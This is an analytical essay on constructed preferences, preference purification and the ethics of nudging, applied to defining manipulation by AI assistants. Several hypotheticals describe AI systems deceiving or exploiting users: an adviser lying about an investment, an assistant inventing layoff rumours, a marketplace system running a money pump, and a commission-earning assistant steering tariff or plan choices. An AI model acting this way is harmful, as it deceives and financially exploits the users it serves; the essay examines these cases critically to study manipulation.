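Choice blindness is weaker evidence that preferences are constructed than it first appears. Participants may have had a slight but real preference for the face they chose, then lost track of which one it was. Some even explained the swapped choice by describing the original face, saying they liked her smile when the woman in the photograph was solemn. The experiments are stronger evidence against a common test for true preferences, which is to ask people whether they stand by a choice and why. People can stand by a choice that someone else made for them, and arguing for it may lead them to prefer it.

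### What people learn from markets

Economists who doubt that preferences are constructed often point to what happens with practice. A person whose choices and prices disagree can lose money to anyone who notices. The player in the earlier example chooses the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 14. A trader can sell her the long shot for 14, swap it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and then buy the safer bet back for 8. She ends up 6 chips poorer with no bet, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which economists call a money pump.

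Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put participants through trades of this kind in 1990, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. James Cox and David Grether got a similar result with repeated auctions, in which participants' bids became consistent with their choices. The pressure apparently has to be strong and sustained, since Slovic notes that reversals persisted in one experiment where participants could trade their bets and in another that used a money pump.

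In 1996 Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to discredit the original preference reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which says that people do have consistent preferences but need experience to discover them. In his account, people's first responses to an unfamiliar task are impulsive and short-sighted. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect what they want, and later they also learn to take account of how other people will behave. If Plott is right, the people in experiments on constructed preferences are mostly still at the first stage.

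However, consistency alone can't show that people have discovered their preferences. The player in the money pump can stop her losses either by lowering her price for the long shot or by starting to choose it. Both changes would make her consistent, and her losses give her no more reason to make one than the other. To support discovery, experience would have to lead people to the same preferences from different starting points.

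In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, groups of six to eight students bid the payment they would require to listen to an unpleasant noise. The three lowest bidders in each group heard it and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Before the auction, some groups had considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. Over nine rounds, bids converged within each group, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not move closer to each other. For the longest noise, the low-anchor groups bid an average of 67 cents and the high-anchor groups $2.11. Someone who saw only one group's bids converge might have concluded that the students were discovering how much avoiding the noise was worth to them.

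The experiment had only 53 students, and none of them had to live with a bad bargain for long, but it shows that a market can settle on an arbitrary value. In an auction, people learn what others bid as well as what they like, and Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in Cox and Grether's earlier work also adjusted to the market price. Plott's hypothesis is more plausible where people learn about the thing itself from experience, such as by trying three kinds of running shoe over several years and finding out which of them hurts.

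### Tastes that exist before their objects

Itamar Simonson defends stable preferences differently in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He argues that research on construction has concentrated on showing that context can sway choices, and has neglected what people bring to those choices. He proposes that people have inherent preferences, dispositions to like or dislike things that may stay dormant until the person encounters the right object. A person could be disposed to love a product that nobody has invented yet. She could not report this preference in advance, and context might easily sway her early guesses about the product, but her reaction when she finally used it would not be produced by how somebody asked the question.

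Studies of twins lend this some support. Simonson and Aner Sela (2011) found that identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in some of their tastes, including their liking for chocolate, jazz and science fiction films. Genes presumably affect these tastes through more general dispositions of the kind Simonson has in mind, since they can't encode an opinion about a particular film.

Inherent preferences are a good answer to the strong view, but they don't show that people have a complete ranking of their options. A disposition to enjoy chocolate doesn't determine how much a person would pay for it. Values don't determine a complete ranking either. Kanwal and Tran review research finding that people in different cultures organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and that these values persist over time. They add that values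 guide behaviour without fully determining it. Two people who both care about security and achievement can rank a safe job and a promising one in opposite orders, and one person could change their ranking from day to day.

### How far presentation moves choices in practice

Laboratory researchers design their questions to bring out an effect, so it helps to look at nudges that institutions have tried on the public. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a normal curve, the average nudged person ranks above about 67 percent of people who received no nudge, compared with 50 percent if nudges had no effect. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as a new default, had larger effects than information or reminders.

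The same literature showed signs of publication bias, which arises because journals are more likely to print studies that find an effect. Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for it and put the average effect at 0.04, with a range of uncertainty from zero to 0.14. At 0.04, the average nudged person would be ahead of about 52 percent of people who weren't nudged. They also found that effects varied widely between nudges, so some may work well even if the average is close to zero.

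In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of the problem by obtaining every trial that two large American nudge units had run, published or not. These 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17 percent. In nudge trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the units' nudges changed letters, emails or other messages, so the figures are weak evidence about defaults.

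These numbers don't directly measure how much of what people want is constructed. A letter can fail because nobody opens it, and a reminder can work because it helps people do what they already meant to do. Still, most people in these trials did what they would have done without the nudge. If people generally had only the presentation to go on, ordinary changes of wording should affect their choices much more than this.

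### Which choices are most open to construction

The evidence favours moderate construction for most choices, and the strong view is at best true of a few odd cases like the poetry reading. People are most likely to construct a preference when they have to trade one thing they want against another and have no practised way of doing it. Unfamiliar options make construction more likely because people cannot draw on how they felt last time. Similarly, Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes later preferences mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. Construction is also more likely in rare decisions, such as choosing a career or a major operation, because people don't get repeated feedback on them. Complexity probably matters mainly because complicated choices contain more trade-offs, but there is less direct evidence about it.

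Preferences are least open to construction when one option is better in every way the person cares about, or when the person has often chosen among the same options and lived with the results. But familiarity gives only partial protection. Anchors changed what students would pay even for familiar products like wine and chocolate. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, asking people to recall what they had paid for similar things did not weaken the effect. Experience seems to make a person's preference between two wines more stable than their sense of how much money either is worth to them.

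The choice between the two job offers has most of the features that tend to make people construct a preference. The user is comparing pay with free time, she has probably never worked a four-day week, and she will not make this choice often. But like the wine buyer, she may have a range in mind instead of a single figure. Suppose she would give up $5,000 a year for free Fridays without hesitation and would never give up $40,000. The actual difference of $15,000 falls between the two, so the assistant's question can lead her to either choice. If the difference were $40,000, she would have a preference before anybody asked, and an assistant that talked her out of it would be changing a preference she already had.

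## Manipulation as departure from a true preference

If manipulation means leading people away from what they truly prefer, we need a way to identify their true preferences when their answers depend on how the question is asked. The most promising idea builds Sunstein and Thaler's test for bad decisions into the definition, so that an influence is manipulative if it leads people away from what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

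Defining manipulation as departure from a true preference is stronger than defining it by what people currently want. Suppose an AI adviser lies about the returns on a worthless investment, and the user then wants to buy it. Buying it would satisfy her current preference, but she would not have that preference if she knew the facts, so the lie counts as manipulation. An adviser that told her the truth would also change her mind, but towards what she would choose with full information. The definition's other conditions cover familiar tactics such as distracting people, overwhelming them with complicated terms or tempting them when they are tired.

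The definition also offers an answer to the argument from construction, because it doesn't require the person to have a preference stored in memory. Someone who has never compared two jobs might still choose one of them after perfect deliberation, and an influence could lead her away from it.

A further condition is necessary because a friend who passes on a false rumour in good faith may also lead someone away from what she would choose with full information. Goodin's requirement of deception or Whitfield's requirement of hidden intentions could serve as that condition. But adding a condition does not help if perfect deliberation would not lead to one particular choice.

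### What the cafeteria director is aiming at

Sunstein and Thaler argue that the cafeteria director can't aim at her customers' true preferences, because customers have none before she arranges the counter. Yet in their later book *Nudge* (2008), they describe their aim as making people better off "as judged by themselves". To meet that aim, the director has to know how customers would judge the dishes, which seems to require the prior preferences they supposedly lack.

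Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, suggest that the two claims use "preference" in different senses. In the first, a preference is a ranking that a person's choices consistently reveal, and the customers have no such ranking. In the second, it is the ranking they would act on if they made no errors. The director's task is to reconstruct this second ranking, a process the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification.

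The distinction removes the contradiction, but it relies on the assumption that the purified ranking does not depend on the display. If customers who made no errors would still favour whichever dish was at the front, knowing their purified preferences would not help the director decide what to put there. Infante and colleagues object that Sunstein and Thaler never defend this assumption. Sunstein and Thaler make the uncontroversial point that real people lack Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's willpower, and they encourage readers to infer that this is why presentation affects choices.

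### Purifying a choice between gambles

Some economists have turned purification into a calculation. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers conflict with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. In this theory, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the largest total. The economists propose to estimate from the survey how far the patient over- or underweights probabilities and losses, remove these distortions, and let the physician act on the corrected preferences.

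Infante and colleagues test the method on a well-known puzzle, the Allais paradox. People consider two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing
- an 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000

Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10 percent chance in the second. Expected utility theory rules out this combination. Let u be the utility of $500,000 and v the utility of $2,500,000, and set the utility of nothing at zero. Taking the certain money implies that u > 0.10v + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.10v. Taking the 10 percent chance in the second choice implies the opposite, that 0.10v > 0.11u.

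A rival theory, cumulative prospect theory, explains the pattern by replacing each probability p with a decision weight w(p). The two choices are compatible if w(1.00) − w(0.99) is sufficiently larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10), meaning that the step from 99 to 100 percent matters more to people than the step from 10 to 11 percent. The purification method treats this difference as an error and corrects it, but Infante and colleagues ask what the error is. The experimenter has told people all the probabilities, and anyone just told that a chance is 1 percent would report it as 1 percent. People therefore don't hold false beliefs about the probabilities, even though they choose as if they did.

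Even someone who accepts expected utility theory can fix a violation of it in two ways. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, found that he had the combination of preferences it forbids. He redescribed the gambles as lottery tickets, reflected on them again, and reversed his preference in the second choice, feeling that he had corrected an error. He would have been just as consistent if he had reversed his preference in the first choice, and nothing in the theory favours one repair over the other.

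### SuperReasoner and the cream cake

Returning to the cafeteria, Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent, and would even pay a little extra for it. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also has perfect attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choices reveal Joe's true preferences. Infante and colleagues argue that SuperReasoner might also choose according to where the cake stands:

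1. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.
2. He could calculate which is better overall if some formula converted these facts into a single ranking. But neither behavioural economics nor the theory of rational choice gives any reason to think that such a formula always exists, so his values may leave the question open.
3. He still has to eat something, and because he has Joe's feelings, he feels drawn to the more prominent dish.
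4. Acting on that feeling breaks no rule of sound reasoning, since he has not concluded that the other dish is better.

SuperReasoner can agree that cake is no more valuable at the front of the counter and still let its position determine his choice when his reasons don't.

One might reply that a truly rational person must be able to rank any two options, so SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap by making up a preference, arbitrarily if necessary. Infante and colleagues answer that we might have no way of finding out which preference he would make up, and that it would hardly be Joe's anyway.

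Thoma (2026) develops this point in *The precision fallacy*. She grants that people ought to have precise preferences, but denies that we can infer from this precisely what is in their interest before they have formed those preferences. Her example is a choice between a small flat with a short commute and tasteful fixtures, and a large flat near nature with a long commute and tacky fixtures. A person might favour the first flat after an annoying journey to work, and the second in an estate agent's office full of beautiful pictures of nature. Rationality may require that she settle on one flat and stick with it, yet not determine which one.

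This is a serious problem for the definition of manipulation. Suppose an AI system runs the cafeteria's ordering screen and puts the cake at the top, and Joe orders cake. To apply the definition, we have to decide what the screen looks like under ideal conditions before we can ask what he would order. If the cake is still at the top, SuperReasoner also orders cake, so the system has not led Joe away from anything. By the same reasoning, no arrangement of the screen could manipulate him. If the fruit is at the top instead, SuperReasoner orders fruit, so the system has led Joe away from it. But then putting the fruit at the top would also count as manipulation, compared with a screen that had the cake at the top. Either both arrangements count as manipulation or neither does, whatever the system's reason for choosing one.

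### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues trace the mistake to a picture of people as perfectly rational agents inside psychological shells. In this picture, the shell causes errors, and purification is an attempt to see through it. They object that psychologists have no use for such an agent. If Joe takes the cake, he does so because its prominence drew his attention to its attractions, and the same kind of explanation applies if he takes the fruit. Calling one of these choices correct doesn't help explain either.

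Some psychologists distinguish a fast, automatic system of thought from a slow, reflective one. The reflective system probably evolved later, to support the automatic one. Although it might look like the inner agent, there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete ranking of everything on its own.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. In his version of the story, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These facts about an ordinary person are enough to infer that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and therefore that he truly prefers the fruit.

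Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, respond by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. When he looks in the mirror and notices his waistline, he regrets the cake. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. We can't settle the matter by asking Joe which situation brings out his true self, because his answer may depend on the situation in which we ask.

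Both sides could be right about different people. If Joe regretted the cake while he was still eating it, and regretted it again the next day when he was hungry and standing at the same counter, we could reasonably conclude that he preferred the fruit. Hausman's inference fails when the regret depends on the context, and we can find out whether it does for a particular person.

Hausman also suggests asking people what they prefer in an experiment that presents the options without bias. Preference reversals make this difficult, because choosing between options and pricing them both look like fair ways to ask, but they can produce opposite rankings.

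Another defence replaces the inner agent with structural rationality, or how well a person's attitudes fit together. On this account, a person's purified preferences are those of the most similar possible version of that person whose attitudes are all consistent. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, knows that the choice is his, and intends to choose cake. He would be consistent if he intended to choose fruit instead, and this can be true without a consistent Joe already existing inside him.

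However, Joe would also become consistent by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Either change alters one attitude, so neither version of Joe is obviously closer to the real one. A defender of this view can choose between them using outside evidence, such as that health is usually good for people. That may be a sensible way to estimate what would benefit Joe, but it changes the definition of manipulation. An AI system that talked him into cake would count as manipulative because it led him away from what is generally good for people, rather than from what he wants. Thoma warns that economists make a similar mistake when they assume, as they tend to, that consumers really prefer the healthier option. General knowledge about human welfare is also unlikely to settle whether free Fridays are worth $15,000 a year.

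Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, accepts that true preferences may sometimes depend on context. He argues that economists should find out why a choice varies with context before deciding whether they may correct it. For instance, Joe might take cake instead of fruit because a pillar hid the fruit, or because he saw both and his values left the choice open. Correcting his choice seems reasonable in the first case, but there is nothing to correct in the second. This is a plausible way to keep some true preferences without assuming that everyone has a complete set. But it requires knowing how the context affected the choice, and once we know that, we might be able to judge the influence without first reconstructing a preference.

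### Keeping only the rankings that hold across frames

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2008) propose that one option ranks above another, roughly, if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choice changes with the frame, Bernheim and Rangel leave the two options unranked. They prove that, under weak assumptions, these rankings never run in a circle.

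An experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler shows how this works. Some students said, for each of a series of amounts of money, whether they would rather have the money or a mug. Others were given a mug and said whether they would sell it for each amount. In both cases, a student would leave with either a mug or the money. Yet the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12 and the median seller at $7.12, perhaps because giving up a mug feels like a loss. As Infante and colleagues note, we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

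The two medians come from different groups of students, but for illustration we can treat them as one person's two values. Her responses to three amounts would then be:

| Amount | Choosing between mug and money | Owning the mug and deciding whether to sell | Ranking that holds in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | Mug above $2 |
| $5 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | None |
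| $9 | Takes the money | Sells the mug | $9 above mug |

Any amount between $3.12 and $7.12 gives the same result as $5. We can revise the definition so that manipulation requires leading someone to an option they rank below another available option in every frame. An AI buyer that gets the student to give up her mug for $2 may be manipulating her. If it gets her to take $5 by presenting the exchange as a choice instead of a sale, it isn't leading her away from a ranking she holds in every frame.

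Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, doubts that Bernheim and Rangel have escaped the problem. If people's choices depend on context, he sees no reason why the standard for judging those choices should be independent of it. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach by starting from people's desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. She accepts that people combine these desires into a preference only when they have to choose. Making the same choice in every frame suggests that a person's desires clearly favour one option. If the choice changes between frames, the desires may not be precise enough to settle it. This interpretation needs neither an inner rational agent nor a preference stored in memory, so it is compatible with moderate construction.

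Sugden prefers to stop ranking options and to count people as better off whenever they gain opportunities. This respects people's choices, whatever led to them, but it does little to identify manipulation, because every new offer from an AI system would count as an extra opportunity, even if the system had designed it to confuse people.

### Deciding which choices to leave out

Bernheim and Rangel's rule has a weakness if every choice counts. Suppose an AI buyer falsely tells the student that her mug contains poisonous lead, and she sells it for $2. She has now chosen $2 over the mug, so the mug no longer ranks above $2 under the rule. The lie has removed the ranking that would have shown what was wrong with the sale. Any manipulative influence that worked even once could do the same.

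Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to exclude choices made under "suspect" conditions, which impair people's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out their plans. Excluding the sale restores the ranking. But many influences are harder to classify than a lie about poison. A countdown clock on a purchase might impair people's attention or usefully remind them of a deadline, and flattery might distort their judgement or just put them in a good mood. Deciding which conditions are suspect is close to deciding which influences are manipulative. The definition then risks being circular, because we would need the ranking to identify manipulation but would have to exclude manipulated choices to find the ranking.

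Bernheim later proposed a narrower test that might avoid this circularity. As Thoma explains, Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person understood the options or their results in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and would have chosen something else without that misunderstanding. A buyer who misreads a price and overpays meets both conditions, and we can establish this without mentioning manipulation.

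However, the test is too narrow. A student who can't check the story about the lead isn't misreading the information available to her, since all of it supports the lie. We could compare her beliefs with the facts instead, which would exclude the sale. But influences that work without false beliefs, including pressure, temptation and flattery, would still pass. If we count the choices people make under pressure, few rankings will hold in every frame. If we exclude them, we need a reason that doesn't already assume the pressure is manipulative. We can therefore avoid circularity for deception, but it remains a risk for much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

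### Worse off by every ranking

Some influences leave people worse off no matter which of their conflicting answers we treat as their true preference. The clearest example is a money pump, in which a trader exploits the conflict for profit.

Imagine a user who has $200 and uses an online marketplace where an AI system makes her offers. When she chooses between two vouchers, she prefers a spa day to a balloon flight. When she values them separately, she puts the spa day at $60 and the flight at $90, and she will buy for anything less than these amounts and sell for anything more. The system has learned this, and it makes three offers:

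1. It offers her the balloon flight for $88. She values the flight at $90, so she buys it and has $112 left.
2. It offers to exchange the flight for a spa day. She prefers the spa day in a direct choice, so she accepts.
3. It offers $62 for the spa day. She values the spa day at $60, so she sells it and has $174.

The user again has no voucher, but she has $26 less than before. After two more rounds, she has $122.

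We can see that something has gone wrong without knowing whether she truly prefers the spa day or the flight. She began and ended with neither voucher, so the only change is that she has $78 less, and she prefers more money to less whether we go by her choices or her prices. She agreed to every trade, but would have refused the series if she had seen it as a whole. Her loss comes from the prices, since exchanging vouchers would not harm her by itself. Thoma makes the same point about switching back and forth between the flats, which need not be against a person's interests unless an estate agent charges a fee for every switch.

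The user might learn to avoid such trades, as people did in Chu and Chu's experiment, but an AI system could make this harder by spreading the trades over months and using different vouchers each time.

A money pump gives us a minimal test for departure from what someone wants. Establishing manipulation requires a further condition, because a trader who innocently accepted every exchange the user requested could cause the same loss. The test is also little help with influences that don't lead to a sure loss. The student with the mug values it differently when buying and selling, but no trader can pump her by the same method, since she would buy it only for less than $3.12 and sell it only for more than $7.12. Infante and colleagues give the more extreme example of a person who refuses every exchange. Nobody can turn this person into a money pump, even though what they end up with depends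 entirely on what they started with.

### Identical energy at different prices

A single transaction can also depart from what someone wants if the options can be ranked objectively. Infante and colleagues accept that true preferences are fairly uncontroversial in retail energy markets, where competing suppliers sell the same product at different prices. We can assume that customers prefer to pay less for the same amount of energy, yet they often fail to pick the cheapest tariff when tariffs are complicated.

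Suppose one supplier charges $10 a month plus 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, and another charges $25 a month plus 24 cents. A household that uses 400 kilowatt-hours a month would pay 10 + 120 = $130 to the first supplier and 25 + 96 = $121 to the second. An AI assistant that earns a commission from the first supplier could draw attention to that supplier's low monthly charge without mentioning the total. If the household signed up, it would pay $108 a year more than with the second supplier. Even if the assistant never lied, it would have led the household away from a preference that nobody has to construct in the moment, which is to pay less for the same energy.

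Such cases are rarer than they may seem. If one supplier has better customer service or uses more renewable energy, the customer has to weigh that against the price, and there is no longer an objective ranking. There is also no objective ranking of a mug and $5, or of cake and fruit.

### The verdict on the two job offers

The user with two job offers is in the same position as the student choosing between a mug and $5. She would not give up even $40,000 a year for free Fridays, however the question was framed, so an assistant that led her to give up $45,000 would be leading her away from a stable preference. But the jobs actually differ by $15,000, and at that amount her answer depends on how the question is framed. Under this definition, neither the paid assistant nor the unpaid one manipulates her, unless some other settled wish decides between the jobs.

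We could avoid this result by excluding her answer to the paid assistant and keeping her answer to the unpaid one, but only if we already believed that the commission makes the paid assistant's question manipulative. The same question from the unpaid assistant would affect her attention in the same way.

Worse, under this definition, some lies that determine a user's choice do not count as manipulation. Suppose the assistant invents a rumour of layoffs at the better-paid firm, and the user therefore takes the job with free Fridays. With full information she could have chosen either job, so the lie has not made her depart from a true preference. One could object that she chose the job because of something false, but that objection is about how the assistant influenced her, and it would apply whichever job she took.

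## The ethics of nudging as a standard for AI

People who design nudges often have to present a choice to others who have no settled preference about it. The debate over when nudging is acceptable has produced several conditions that, at first sight, can apply even if people have no true preference. An AI assistant that helps people choose is a choice architect because it decides how to present the options. We could therefore apply the same conditions to it and call its influence manipulative when it breaks them.

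### Steering that nobody can avoid

Defenders of nudging often start from the fact that nobody can offer a choice without presenting it in some way. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 percent of people survive an operation or that 10 percent die. She can give both figures, but she has to say one first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders conclude that deliberately picking a frame is not manipulative, since the surgeon had to use some frame anyway.

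Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 patients would agree to the operation after hearing the survival rate, and 60 after hearing the death rate. If everyone who would agree after hearing the death rate would also agree after hearing the survival rate, then 60 patients would agree in either case, 20 would refuse in either case, and the other 20 would decide differently depending on the frame. The surgeon cannot avoid influencing those 20, because even if she tosses a coin to choose the frame for each patient, about half of them will have the operation because of how the coin landed.

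Some influence is therefore unavoidable, but that doesn't entitle the surgeon to use it for any purpose she likes. Jones was bound to bump into somebody in the crowded subway car, but he was still wrong to bump his rival out of the door. A surgeon who gives the survival rate because her hospital earns more from operations is wrong in a similar way.

The comparison is imperfect because Jones could have stood still and left the bumping to chance, whereas a surgeon who knows about framing can no longer influence her patients by accident. Even if she tosses a coin to choose a frame, she has decided how to treat them. She therefore needs a reason to prefer one frame, and concern for the patient's welfare seems a good one. But then her reason makes the frame acceptable, and the fact that she had to choose one doesn't help justify it. Defenders of nudging still need a test that separates good reasons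 from bad ones.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein's test is whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The phrase doesn't specify whether people should judge before or after the nudge. The answer makes no difference in many of the cases in Sunstein's (2017) *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but sometimes forgets, and he is glad when his doctor sends him reminders. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and the frightening pictures on cigarette packets get him to quit. Both men wanted the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards. Sunstein compares helpful nudges to a GPS device, which is paternalistic about the route but lets the driver choose the destination.

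Other people have no preference in advance. Mary, for example, is enrolled by default in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less than the alternatives. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If her default had been a Gold plan, which costs more and covers more, she would have been just as happy with that.

A hypothetical example shows how much the test allows. An AI system helps 1,000 employees choose between a basic health plan and a comprehensive one. It enrols everyone in one plan by default, and they can switch with one click. Before the system says anything, 150 employees firmly want the basic plan and 100 firmly want the comprehensive plan. The other 750 have no preference and keep the default. A month later, the system asks everyone whether they are better off than they would have been with the other plan. The 250 with firm preferences say yes, because they have the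 plan they wanted, and so do 700 of the other 750.

| | Basic plan as default | Comprehensive plan as default |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the basic plan | 150 + 750 = 900 | 150 |
| Employees in the comprehensive plan | 100 | 100 + 750 = 850 |
| Employees who say they are better off | 250 + 700 = 950 | 250 + 700 = 950 |

Both defaults pass the test with 95 percent approval, although 750 people end up in a different plan depending on which default is used. If an insurer pays the system's owner $200 for each comprehensive plan, changing the default from basic to comprehensive earns the owner $150,000 (750 × $200), and nobody has grounds to object under the test. Relying on people's earlier judgements wouldn't help, because the 250 employees with firm preferences get what they want under either default and the other 750 had no earlier judgement to consult.

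### What Sunstein and Sugden make of such cases

Sunstein accepts that the test can't give a single answer for people like Mary, but replies that it still rules some answers out, since a default would fail if people came to dislike it. He also thinks a great many real nudges resemble Luke's reminders. When several nudges pass the test, he would have choice architects look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively.

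In the example, 150 of the 250 employees who chose for themselves, or 60 percent, wanted the basic plan. This is some reason to make it the default. But the other 750 were undecided, and they might also differ in health or income. Evidence about welfare could also justify a default, for instance by showing that people with young children do better with the comprehensive plan. That default would then be based on what is good for employees rather than on their own judgement.

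Sugden, who had criticised the test, answered in a 2017 reply also called *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*. His main objection concerns another of Sunstein's cases. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing how much he could lose without it, and Thomas agrees and is content. If the doctor had advised against the operation in the same way, Thomas would have been content with that too. Sugden adds that shortly before the operation, Thomas might look at a medical website that uses the opposite frame and wish he had chosen differently. In Sugden's view, the doctor has put Thomas in a context where he judges one way, rather than replacing an old preference with a new one, and he may soon be in another context. Because his judgement depends on the context, we can't use it to decide in which context he should choose.

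This objection seems right to me for people like Thomas and Mary. It would also apply to the 700 contented employees if a leaflet about the other plan could change their minds. It is much weaker in Luke's case, because he would want his reminders in any context.

Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people are like Ted, who knows that he lacks self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, large or small, and 70 percent said yes. Sugden thinks this sets the bar very low. He also notes that the question began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them, such as a button that locks online gamblers out of their accounts. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million users, people used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week,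 or one in 900. Some people with a problem will never press the button, so this is probably an underestimate. Still, a company that says its AI system helps users resist temptation should be able to point to something like a request from the user.

### Easy refusal and disclosure

Most defenders of nudging add that people must be able to refuse easily. An experiment in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) suggests that this condition guarantees very little. The researchers offered free hot chocolate to 210 people at an American university. Sometimes a sign said that the drink came with whipped cream unless the customer specified otherwise, and sometimes that it came without. Refusing took a few words. Everybody took the cream when it was the default, compared with 6 percent when it wasn't. People may not care much about free whipped cream, but accepting it by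 default didn't show that they preferred it.

Another common condition is publicity. Citizens expect to be able to examine what their government is doing and why, and publicity also responds to the worry that nudges work only when people don't notice them. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges "typically work best in the dark". He distinguished between telling the public that an institution uses a certain kind of nudge and making each nudge recognisable to the people it affects. A 2011 House of Lords report considered direct disclosure more ethical, but accepted nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because full disclosure might make them less effective.

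If the House of Lords was right, disclosure would at least protect people. Steffel and colleagues tested this at some of the hot chocolate sessions by adding a second sign that explained the default and its purpose. With this sign, 90 percent of people took the cream when it was the default and 2 percent when it wasn't, so the default mattered almost as much as it did without the sign.

In another of their experiments, 817 people imagined choosing energy-saving upgrades for an apartment. They chose an average of 11.2 out of 14 when the rent included the upgrades by default, and 5.5 when they had to add them. The gap was about the same whether the landlord explained the effect of the default before or after they chose, even if he admitted that he wanted a tax break. However, people thought the landlord was more ethical when he explained it beforehand, and they were more willing to deal with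 him again. A self-interested choice architect could therefore improve its reputation through disclosure while losing little influence.

In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues studied a more serious decision, the medical care people would want near death. Participants filled in a hypothetical form on which boxes were already ticked, some in favour of prolonging life and others in favour of comfort, depending on the form. Across five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes, 47 percent of answers favoured comfort when it was the default and 30 percent when it wasn't, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among participants who had read a warning about the defaults, the gap was about 10 points. When the researchers then told the unwarned participants about the defaults and gave them a fresh form with no boxes ticked, the gap was still 11 points.

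The disclosure also told participants that others had received the opposite default, so they had no good reason to treat the ticked boxes as advice. Yet the defaults had no clear effect on a more general question in the same form. With either default, more than three-quarters of participants said their overall goal was relief from pain rather than a longer life. They seem to have had a settled view of the goal, but not of what it implied for dialysis.

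In most later experiments, disclosing a nudge made little difference to its effect. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, found only a few exceptions, including one in which disclosure reduced the share of participants who donated part of a bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications. On average, nudges affected behaviour slightly more when people knew about them, by 0.12 standard deviations, but this difference disappeared among studies that included a group without a nudge.

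These results may not generalise far. About 88 percent of them concern defaults, and only two of the studies took place in the field. In many experiments the nudge encouraged people to do something for the researchers, such as answer extra questions without pay, so a disclosure could sound like a request. Many participants also failed to understand the disclosure. Michaelsen cites several studies in which only about half of participants or fewer could answer simple questions about it, so we know more about the effects of announcing a nudge than about the effects of people being aware of it.

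Steffel and colleagues found that defaults had less effect when people first wrote down why they might want the standard or the upgraded version of each apartment feature. The gap between the two defaults fell from 4.4 upgrades to 2.4. Making people wait for a minute before choosing did not reduce it. People apparently needed to consider both options, and neither a warning nor extra time was enough to make them do so.

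These experiments suggest that defaults don't depend on deceit, which gives some support to defenders of nudging. But they also suggest that disclosure does little to protect people. A rule that requires only an explanation would therefore permit most of the influence that people wanted to control.

### Building skills and protecting opportunities

Some critics of nudging would rather not steer people towards any particular choice. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) contrasts nudges with boosts, which aim to improve people's ability to make decisions. A headline might report that a medicine doubles the risk of a blood clot. A reader who has learned to ask for the absolute numbers may discover that the risk rises from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000, and she can ask the same question about the next headline. A patient with a similar habit could turn the surgeon's survival rate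 into a death rate before deciding.

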